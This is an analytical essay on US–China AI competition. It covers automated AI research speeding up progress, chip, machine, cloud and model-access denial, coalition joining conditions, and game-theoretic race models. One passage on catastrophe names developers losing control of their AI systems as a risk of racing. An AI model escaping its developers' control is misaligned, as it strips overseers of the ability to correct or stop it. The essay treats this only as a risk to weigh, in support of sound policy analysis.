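The argument that a seven-month lead could be decisive depends on AI taking over AI research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a small lead could grow quickly once one side automates this work, because its models would help it build better ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that if AI progress accelerates enough, "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

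A single speed-up isn't enough to keep widening the leader's advantage. Suppose AI doubles a developer's pace once its models reach a certain level, and the leader reaches that level seven months before the follower. In those seven months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 14 months at the old pace. Then the follower speeds up too, and the capability gap settles at those 14 months' worth of progress, though the follower is still seven months behind in calendar time. If every advance brings another speed-up, the capability gap keeps widening even while the calendar gap stays the same. It widens further if something, such as a shortage of chips, prevents the follower from speeding up.

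METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence that an acceleration has begun. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

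An acceleration like this may also be hard for outsiders to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent models Anthropic had not released helped push the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. A foreign government that judged American progress by the products on sale would underestimate it, and a government that knew this might assume the worst about the unreleased models.

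Some people at METR take the finding very seriously. Cotra (2026), who works there but took no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In its more measured *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

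A month earlier, Google had reached a different conclusion about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI had automated some parts of the process, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's tone then changed. In late November, the new head of Google DeepMind credited recursive self-improvement for Gemini's progress, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?", 2026).

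Both findings could be right, because they concern different companies, and METR measured improvement on tasks with clear answers while Google looked at the whole research process. METR's estimate deserves more weight than an executive's remark because METR is independent and saw internal data, though readers can't check much of it. But the estimate is weak evidence about the gap between countries. If Chinese developers get the same speed-up seven months later, the US lead grows in capability but not in time. To judge what it would give up by accepting a cap, a government would need to know whether Chinese developers will do so, which METR did not set out to answer.

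### Reasons to doubt that winning is decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a small lead in AI would be decisive. If AI capability were measured in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but that would not mean it could overpower one at level 29. Their objection concerns the size of the gap, so it applies however capable AI becomes. Two countries could both have superhuman systems without either being able to dominate the other.

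A leading state might find it difficult to open up a large gap, because followers can train their own models on a leading model's answers or steal the model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of cybersecurity on which a company at the top level could keep out the most capable state hackers. In 2025 experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3. A follower that could steal each new model would never be far behind if it had the skills and computing power to use it. Followers could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers.

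They also cite work by Miles Brundage and a co-author on diminishing returns, which says that each advance at the frontier takes more computing power and data than the last. That would make leading harder than following. METR's finding that progress has sped up, with no obvious bottleneck ahead, counts against this part of the case, though faster progress does not prevent theft or sabotage.

Other doubts concern how fast anyone can put AI to use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations adapt, which will be slower. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers, while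 running a ministry, fighting a war and persuading a general to trust a new system are all open-ended.

If they are right, a country with slightly older models and better institutions could get more out of AI than the country that invented the newest ones. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues from the premise that superintelligence could be decisive, but it also allows that the leading developer would not necessarily gain a military advantage if AI spread gradually through the economy, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add an argument from Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who expect military strength to keep depending on large numbers of weapons such as drones. These weapons have to be manufactured, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

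Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to gaining a decisive advantage from AI. *The Manhattan Trap* says that superintelligence would be decisive only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Patell and Guest set a stricter condition for this than most advocates of racing do: the attacker must reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it would accept. Finding nine submarines out of ten would not be enough if the tenth could destroy several cities. Citing research by Mitre and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, among others, they say that a demanding set of technical conditions would have to be met at the same time. They conclude that it is "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible.

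Deterrence could still weaken. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. AI might find weaknesses in such a submarine much faster than shipyards could fix them. But manufacturing would slow the attacker too, because it would need to build and test whatever exploited the weakness, and it would have no safe way to practise disarming a nuclear power.

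These objections are strong against the idea that a lead of a few months would let one country rule the others, but weaker against the idea that the leader would gain something very valuable. A state with better cyberweapons, faster research and a richer economy could coerce its rivals on trade or territory without being able to defeat them. In the table's terms, the stake might be 100 instead of 1,000, and the leader would then give up 30 instead of 210 under the shared cap. An offer of chips or a trade penalty might well outweigh that loss.

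### What governments seem to believe

A state decides based on what it believes is at stake. Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments may fear a decisive American advantage even if none is possible, and that some might consider war to prevent it. They also cite research finding that Chinese military analysts saw AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the best human Go players, as a sign of American state power, although a private company had built it. If that view persists, Beijing will treat every advance by Anthropic or OpenAI as an American government asset, whatever the company's relations with Washington.

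Official US documents on AI emphasize winning. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and, as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calls victory by the United States and its allies "imperative". In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, but the recommendation committed no money.

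The government's spending looks more modest. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small amount compared with what these companies spend themselves. The low security ratings also seem inconsistent with the rhetoric, because a government convinced that one set of model weights could be decisive would be unlikely to leave them where foreign spies could steal them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that talk of a race to AGI was exaggerated and that no such race was yet under way.

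The chip controls are better evidence that Washington cares about relative gains, because they make American companies give up sales to hold China back. They don't prove that Washington believes AI will give a decisive advantage, since a government that expected AI to be merely very useful to the Chinese army might impose the same controls.

China's published plans emphasize using AI more than reaching superintelligence first. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets suggest that the government expects AI to matter enormously to its economy. They don't show what its military planners expect, and a government that believed AI would give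 it a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

Taken at face value, the Chinese plans suggest that Beijing would give up less by accepting a cap on the most advanced training runs than would a government trying to reach superintelligence first. China could keep putting existing models into factories and hospitals, which would take a great many chips.

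## What the denied inputs are worth to the state that loses them

A coalition could refuse to sell those chips. An outsider would then lose income, as it would under Nordhaus's tariff, because its companies would run fewer AI services and pay more for them. It would also be less able to compete in AI, because without advanced chips it would have trouble building the systems it refused to limit. A country that pays Nordhaus's tariff, by contrast, can still burn as much coal as before.

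For a state that is free to use the inputs as it likes, their value follows the same pattern as the cost of a limit:

value of inputs = ordinary income from them + (chance of prevailing with them − chance without them) × strategic stake

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that losing the inputs costs a state 30 in income and cuts its chance of prevailing from 30 to 10 percent. The state then loses 230 in total if the stake is 1,000, and 50 if the stake is 100. A tariff that took the same 30 in income would cost 30 in both cases, because it would leave the state's chance of prevailing roughly unchanged.

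Most countries have no frontier developers and little prospect of any. Their chance of prevailing is close to zero with or without imported chips, so losing the chips would mainly reduce their income. They would lose more if a hostile neighbor kept its supply.

### How much AI depends on computing power

Denial has this effect only if a state can't do much in frontier AI without a lot of computing power, which Belfield openly assumes. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as it had for GPT-2, and he thinks another increase of that size is possible by 2030. He says his scheme would be much less attractive if larger training runs stopped producing better models, algorithms improved greatly, or developers learned to spread one training run over many sites.

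Better algorithms have already helped Chinese developers narrow the gap by getting more out of less computing power, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. This kind of progress helps followers most. If the operations needed for a given result fall by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a developer repeating a seven-month-old result needs only about half as many operations as the original took. But the leader can apply the same methods to more chips, so efficiency lets others follow with less computing power without making it much easier to lead.

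A state can also train a competitive model without as many chips as its rival. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that China needs only enough chips for one training run on the scale of the leading American ones. It judged that China could match a run on about 100,000 chips and might keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. If current trends continue, though, a single model will take millions of chips by 2030. Denying chips may therefore do little to stop a determined government from training a frontier model now, but a great deal in a few years.

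Running models is different, because a country can always use more chips for it. Twice as many chips can serve twice as many users or run twice as many AI agents on scientific research.

### Chips

Advanced chips are relatively easy to withhold because so few companies make them. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, controls dual-use goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

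China's main substitute is Huawei's Ascend line. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. In H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power on paper, Epoch AI's totals are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output is below 4 percent of Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate, based on a different measure, that Huawei makes 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States.

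Even 4 percent overstates what China can make by itself. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

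Processors are less of a problem for China than memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity to make Ascend processors, it could produce tens of millions a year, far more than China has memory for.

How much a state loses without Nvidia's chips depends on whether it wants to train models or run them. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chips are starting to compete seriously for running finished models but not for training new ones. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's researchers had concluded that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip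 at the time, performed 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI looked at 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90 percent were trained on Western hardware.

A state that is cut off keeps the chips it already owns, but its stockpile soon becomes small compared with what rivals are adding. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That total would then be about 2 million, less than a tenth of what Nvidia will make in 2026 alone.

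The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 how much difference legal sales would make. If the United States sold China no advanced AI chips, it would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, it would add less than four times as much. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct measure of what the chips are worth to China, but it depends heavily on how many B30As Nvidia would have sold.

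Older chips would help almost as much as the newest ones. The Institute for Progress estimates elsewhere that Chinese developers could use Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, to build training supercomputers as capable as American ones for about 50 percent more money. A government that thought AI was decisive would gladly pay that. Being denied chips hurts such a government because it can't buy enough good ones at any price.

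### Chipmaking machines

A state that loses access to chipmaking machines keeps almost all of its computing power at first, but loses the ability to replace foreign chips later. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Without them, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to print those patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and costs more.

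Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Until then, SMIC is unlikely to get beyond roughly the 5-nanometer class. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and TSMC plans to keep improving its processes.

A state that receives chips for joining the coalition has to come back for newer ones every few years, while one that receives these machines could eventually make its own chips and would then have less to lose by leaving. A coalition that wanted to keep its leverage would sell chips and hold back the machines, but a state that wanted technological independence would find that offer much less attractive.

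### Cloud computing

A company can also rent chips abroad instead of importing them. In December 2025, the Chinese company Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a cloud company in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centers in Southeast Asia. American law allowed all of this when Carnegie was writing in May 2026.

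Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, probably near the bottom of that range. It also cites a simulation by ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, that produced a figure of about 1 million. Even 670,000 would be three quarters of what Huawei will make in 2026.

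A supplier can cut off access to rented chips immediately, whereas a chip in a Chinese data center keeps working for years. Cutting off cloud access would therefore give an outsider no time to adjust. But to do this, a coalition would need every host country to check who is really using its data centers, and to break or wait out contracts that often last five to seven years. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that Washington and American AI companies moved in November to block rented chips, smuggled chips and the copying of American models at the same time.

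### Access to models

Ordinary users would lose the least from a ban on access to leading models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A hospital or ministry that lost access to American models could switch to an open-weight model, and no coalition could take back the downloaded copy.

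Chinese companies supply some of the strongest open-weight models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot planned to release the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 so that companies and governments could adapt it and run it on their own systems. Some customers run Chinese models on American hardware. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind the American lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

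Developers depend on access to leading models more than users do, because they can train a new model on a leading one's answers, a technique called distillation. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that without distillation, the American lead might be far larger than seven months. The institute, an advocacy group, points out that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025, about as long as it might take to copy a new model and release the result.

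A steady lag is weak evidence, because it would also appear if followers could repeat each advance at a lower cost. Analysts told Osmonbekov that distillation was not the only explanation. But if the institute is even partly right, a ban would also slow the development of the Chinese models that other outsiders were counting on as a substitute.

### Why the gap between models is a poor measure

Estimates of the American lead vary a good deal. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. In July, Kimi K3 passed Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one ranking of text models, and Axios suggested that the lead had collapsed. By late November the reported gap was growing again, to as much as nine months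 in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026). Stanford University's AI Index compares scores instead of dates and puts the difference at 2.7 percent, according to *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026).

Some of the disagreement comes from how people count the months. Developers release models at irregular intervals, and two models seldom get the same score. Suppose a Chinese model released in December scores 145, and the leading American models scored 143 in March and 148 in July. The gap is nine months counting from the weaker American model and five counting from the stronger. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's models and compare the trends.

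Better counting would still not show how much a state loses when it is denied these inputs. The Chinese developers in these comparisons had stockpiled, smuggled and rented foreign chips, and they could query American models, so their lag is the result of partial denial. Measuring the effect of full denial would require comparing a China with no access to one with complete access, and neither has existed in recent years. Anthropic's paper on 2028 forecasts the effect of tighter controls but does not measure it. In its scenarios, democracies gain a commanding lead if they tighten controls on computing power and distillation, and China stays competitive near the frontier if they don't.

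A comparison of the best models also leaves out how widely each country can use them. If two countries have equally good models, the one with 25 times as many chips can put far more AI agents to work on weapons, medicines and better AI. The gap between the best models could stay at seven months while the gap in what the two countries get from AI keeps growing.

But some of the gap has nothing to do with denial. Brookings notes that Chinese developers are short of money as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even if the United States lifted every restriction, Chinese companies couldn't buy as many chips as their American competitors unless their government helped pay.

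### How the penalty changes with time

Denial should hurt an outsider most at the beginning, before it has built its own factories. But its rivals' chips improve while it builds, which makes the same shortage more damaging. Epoch AI has estimated both effects, counting only the chips Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
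| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Processing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total processing power produced | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The bottom row is roughly the product of the two above it. If Nvidia's chips did not improve, the growth in Chinese memory production would cut Nvidia's overall advantage from about 200 times to about 30. Because its chips keep improving, the advantage falls only to about 100.

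Huawei is trying to move faster. It plans to launch two new chips in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). According to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), the training version will arrive three quarters ahead of schedule, though Huawei admits it can't keep up with demand. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

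Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. It would also be at least six times all the computing power China had at the end of 2025, enough to run AI across a large part of the economy.

The two parts of the penalty would therefore shrink at different speeds. The loss of ordinary income depends mostly on how many chips a country has, and in the optimistic case China could make up much of it by 2030. The strategic loss depends on how many chips a country has compared with its rivals, and that improves much more slowly. A government that mainly wanted economic growth might decide to wait, but one that expected the race to end by 2028 would face the penalty while it was still close to its worst.

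Denial may also speed up China's switch to its own chips. Shortages push Chinese developers onto Huawei's Ascend chips, and the developers find software faults that Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI thinks this could make the chips better than their specifications suggest, though it says the process has barely begun. The Institute for Progress doubts that selling chips to China would do much to slow its drive for self-sufficiency. If China will build its own industry regardless, the coalition has less reason to worry that denial will push it to do so.

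### What denial costs the suppliers

Members of Nordhaus's club make money from their tariff, but a coalition that refuses to sell chips loses money. Nvidia has told investors that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market, according to Tom's Hardware. Bernstein analysts expect Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI processors to fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent, partly because of American controls and partly because Beijing favors Chinese suppliers. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, and it can spend some of that on designing better chips.

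A coalition could copy the tariff more closely by taxing its chip exports to outsiders. That would raise revenue, but only while outsiders continued to buy the chips that denial is meant to withhold.

When factories can't meet world demand, withholding chips from China costs Nvidia less because it can sell them to someone else, probably one of China's rivals. Suppose the members can make 100 chips. If they sell 20 to an outsider that makes none, they keep 80, four times as many as it has. If they refuse, they keep all 100 and lose few sales. Once supply catches up with demand, each refusal means a lost sale, so chip companies have more reason to lobby against the policy.

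Allies would bear part of the cost of a ban on renting computing power to Chinese customers. The Carnegie Endowment expects the data center market in Southeast Asia to exceed $30 billion by 2030, and much of the computing power there will serve those customers. A ban would take business from Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and from the Japanese company that made the deal with Tencent.

Countries that face limits on their own purchases may resist more strongly. Discussing American plans to cap chip sales to a middle tier of countries, CSIS (2025) called it "naive" to presume that these countries would meekly accept permanent dependence. It expected them to seek a place in the favored top tier or drift toward China, and thought some might form their own bloc. Huawei is already exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best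 answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei can't offer these markets much while it is short of chips for customers at home, but it may be able to by 2030.

These costs make the threat less credible than a tariff that pays for itself. Each supplier would do best if it kept selling while the others refused. Having few suppliers makes the threat more credible, because a handful of governments can watch each other fairly easily, and so does fear of the state outside the coalition. If the US government believes that AI will decide who dominates, it should be willing to give up a lot of Nvidia's sales to reduce China's chances. It has no such reason to refuse chips to Brazil, unless it thinks China would end up using them. Denial is therefore a more credible threat against the coalition's main rival than against the smaller states the coalition also wants to recruit.

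## When a larger strategic stake favours joining and when it favours staying out

A state deciding whether to join a coalition has to weigh what the limits would cost it against what denial would cost it, counting both income and its chance of prevailing. It does better as a member when:

d − c ≥ (o − m)V

The ordinary loss from denial is d, and the ordinary cost of compliance is c. The state's chance of prevailing is m as a member and o as an outsider, and V is its strategic stake. The left side is the income the state saves by joining, and the right side is the strategic loss from joining. When V is zero, this reduces to Nordhaus's condition that the penalty must be at least as large as the cost of compliance.

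The condition is only an illustration, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose a state loses 10 from compliance or 60 from denial, and has a 20 percent chance of prevailing as a member and 25 percent as an outsider. Joining saves it 50 but lowers its chance of prevailing by five percentage points, so it joins if its stake is below 1,000 and stays out if its stake is above that. At a stake of 500, the five points are worth 25, so it joins. At 2,000 they are worth 100, so it stays out even though it loses six times as much from denial as it would from compliance.

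Now suppose denial hurts more, and leaves the outsider with a 15 percent chance.

| Strategic stake | Gain from joining, 25% chance outside | Gain from joining, 15% chance outside |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | +25 | +75 |
| 1,000 | 0 | +100 |
| 2,000 | −50 | +150 |

A state that expects AI to decide who dominates will bear any penalty for staying out of the coalition only if it has a better chance of prevailing outside than inside. If its chance is better inside, a higher stake makes it more eager to join.

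Joining gives the state a better chance than staying out if the limits would reduce its chance less than being denied the inputs would. Suppose the state would have a 30 percent chance with all the inputs and no limits, and the limits would lower that to 20 percent. Staying out is better if denial would leave the state at 25 percent, but joining is better if denial would leave it at 15 percent.

A high stake can lead a state to join even when the bargain loses it money. If denial costs only 5 in income and compliance still costs 10, a state with no strategic stake stays out. If its chance of winning the stake is 15 percent outside the bargain and 20 percent inside, it joins once the stake reaches 100.

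### What a coalition can change

A state loses the same amount from a trade penalty whatever its stake, but it loses more from a reduced chance of prevailing when its stake is larger. A drop of one percentage point is a loss of 5 if the stake is 500 and 20 if the stake is 2,000. Trade penalties therefore work better against states with small stakes, and denying inputs works better against states with large ones, provided the denial reduces their chances.

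That may become harder. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls controls on inputs "structurally transient", because more efficient algorithms let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computing power. It recommends that democracies make access to their markets conditional on verifiable safety standards. In the joining condition, better algorithms raise the outsider's chance, and losing market access raises its ordinary penalty. To bring in the state with a stake of 2,000 and a 25 percent chance outside, the coalition would have to raise the ordinary penalty from 60 to 110. If better algorithms raised that chance to 30 percent, the penalty would have to be 210. A penalty that large might reach the limit Bourany describes, which is the country's entire gains from trade.

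The coalition could instead design the limits to make membership less damaging. If the same state kept a 23 percent chance as a member, its strategic loss from joining would fall from 100 to 40, and the original penalty would be enough.

A member's chance also depends on whether its rivals have joined. Suppose it is 20 percent if the state's main rival has joined but only 10 percent if the rival is still outside and unrestricted. A state with a stake of 2,000 would then refuse to join before its rival, even if being denied AI inputs left it with a 15 percent chance. So the cost of joining an AI coalition depends on who is already in it, unlike the cost of joining Nordhaus's club.

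### Which states would join

The strategic stake barely affects the decision of a country with no frontier developers. Such a country joins if losing chips and models would hurt it more than complying with the limits, which is true of most middle powers.

These countries could still care enormously about who wins. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that access to AI capabilities will overwhelmingly determine geopolitical outcomes, and predicts different strategies for superpowers and middle powers. In a follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, eva b writes that middle powers lack the means to compete seriously and may have to make a "Vassal's Wager", allying with a superpower and hoping it respects their sovereignty after it wins. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to secure access to frontier AI and build up complementary industries such as robots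 and semiconductors. It does not recommend that they develop frontier AI themselves, because catching up with the United States seems very hard.

A middle power's stake is therefore better understood as how much better off it would be if a friendly state won rather than an unfriendly one. A country that relied on American protection would have strategic as well as economic reasons to join an American-led coalition. One that expected better treatment from Beijing might refuse, since joining could help the United States win. A country that depends on imported chips is likely to join some coalition, but not necessarily the first to invite it.

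The same post also proposes that middle powers start a coalition by signing a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence, without waiting for the superpowers. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could use their hold on the chip supply chain as leverage, though using it against the United States would put their security at risk.

Powerful states are harder to recruit. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other countries with large economies or armed forces, to join only if it serves their security and economic interests. The United States has little to fear from being denied inputs, because it and its allies control most of the supply. It would join only if membership improved its chance of prevailing or gave it something other than inputs. A shared cap that let China catch up would reduce that chance.

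China's position is less obvious. Its government probably has a large stake, but Huawei can't yet replace Nvidia's chips, so being denied them could reduce China's chances a good deal. A cap that also bound the United States would improve those chances. If China received chips as a member and the United States accepted the same cap, China might do better by joining, however large its stake. The United States, as the leader, would then be harder to persuade, although discussions of AI agreements often treat China as the obvious holdout.

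The coalitions most likely to form would deny China chips and other AI inputs whether or not it accepted limits, so it would have no reason to comply unless the limits on its rivals were valuable enough by themselves.

China's incentive to join would also weaken as it built up its own industry. In the table, a state with a stake of 2,000 gains 150 by joining when its chance of winning outside the agreement is 15 percent, but loses 50 when that chance is 25 percent. Governments with high stakes have the strongest reason to pay for domestic chips before they need them. The states that most want to win therefore tend to end up with the most inputs of their own, which makes withholding inputs least effective against the states the coalition most needs.

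*The IAEA Solution* models a similar exchange, in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. But when technological pre-eminence is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals falls within certain limits. A coalition's offer of chips for restraint could likewise work for a few years and then fail as the gap changes.

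### When the race could end in catastrophe

So far a state has had only two things to fear, lost income and a rival's victory. An unrestricted race could also end in a catastrophe for everyone, for example if developers lost control of their AI systems or the race started a major war. A state that believes this has another reason to accept limits:

d − c + (fall in risk from joining × loss from catastrophe) ≥ (o − m)V

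Here m and o include only victories that avoid the catastrophe. The state with a stake of 2,000 and a 25 percent chance of winning outside needed another 50 to make joining worthwhile. If it would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe, joining would have to reduce the risk of one by 2.5 percentage points to make up that 50.

The total risk of catastrophe matters less to a state's decision than how much of that risk it can remove by joining. Suppose five states race and each has an independent 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 14 percent, but a single state that stops lowers it by less than three points. The added safety also benefits every other state, including those still racing. Catastrophe risk is therefore a reason to want an agreement, but it brings back the free-riding that makes climate agreements difficult.

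A larger strategic stake may also make racing more dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would be extremely dangerous, because the race would make great-power war and loss of control more likely and would undermine liberal democracy. The paper calls this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race.

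*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when a larger stake favours joining and when it favours staying out. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both incur a shared penalty that represents the added risk of catastrophe.

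A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the expected harm that acceleration brings to both countries. Here A is the value of winning, B is the value of losing, and x is the slower country's chance of winning. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the expected harm to each country is 10, both accelerate, which is the prisoner's dilemma. If it is 20, neither wants to accelerate first, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. A high enough risk therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

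Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts many rounds, in which countries earn income from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. In the case with a shared cost of 10, accelerating is worth 6 more than restraint if AGI arrives. If there is a 10 percent chance of that each year, restraint is stable as long as it brings in at least 0.67 more per year than accelerating. The required extra income rises to 6 with a 50 percent chance and to 24 with an 80 percent chance. Chips for running AI services could help a coalition by providing that income, but the offer loses its appeal if a government expects AGI within a year or two.

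*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a bleaker result from a game between the United States and China. Both countries choose sabotage, even though cooperation produces the most economic growth. Repeating the game, or adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike, strengthens the incentives to compete. Adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

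### How good the odds of winning must be

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) quantify the chance of winning that would tempt a state to race. They consider two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI and use special chips to check compliance. Either can secretly break the limits, but once the other finds out, it abandons them too and the race resumes.

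They give the agreement a value of 1. Winning the race safely is worth U(W), while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect wins. Neither side wants to defect if:

U(W)(1 − P(doom))P(W|D) < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as the defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. Aarne and Petrie think inspectors could detect cheating early enough that a defector would be very unlikely to reach that threshold.

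They chose 1.5 as a compromise between the value of about 1 that a state would put on winning if it cared only about keeping its present position, and the value of between 2 and 10 if it valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. Their 10 percent risk estimate comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. They use a higher figure because theirs assumes no international coordination and includes smaller catastrophes.

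The result depends heavily on the value of winning. The table gives the highest chance of winning at which a state would still keep to the agreement.

| Value of winning safely | 10% risk of catastrophe | 33% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 56% | 75% |
| 5 | 22% | 30% |
| 10 | 11% | 15% |

If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. Aarne and Petrie say that defection becomes "extremely tempting" at values this high, though a 33 percent risk of catastrophe could offset the temptation.

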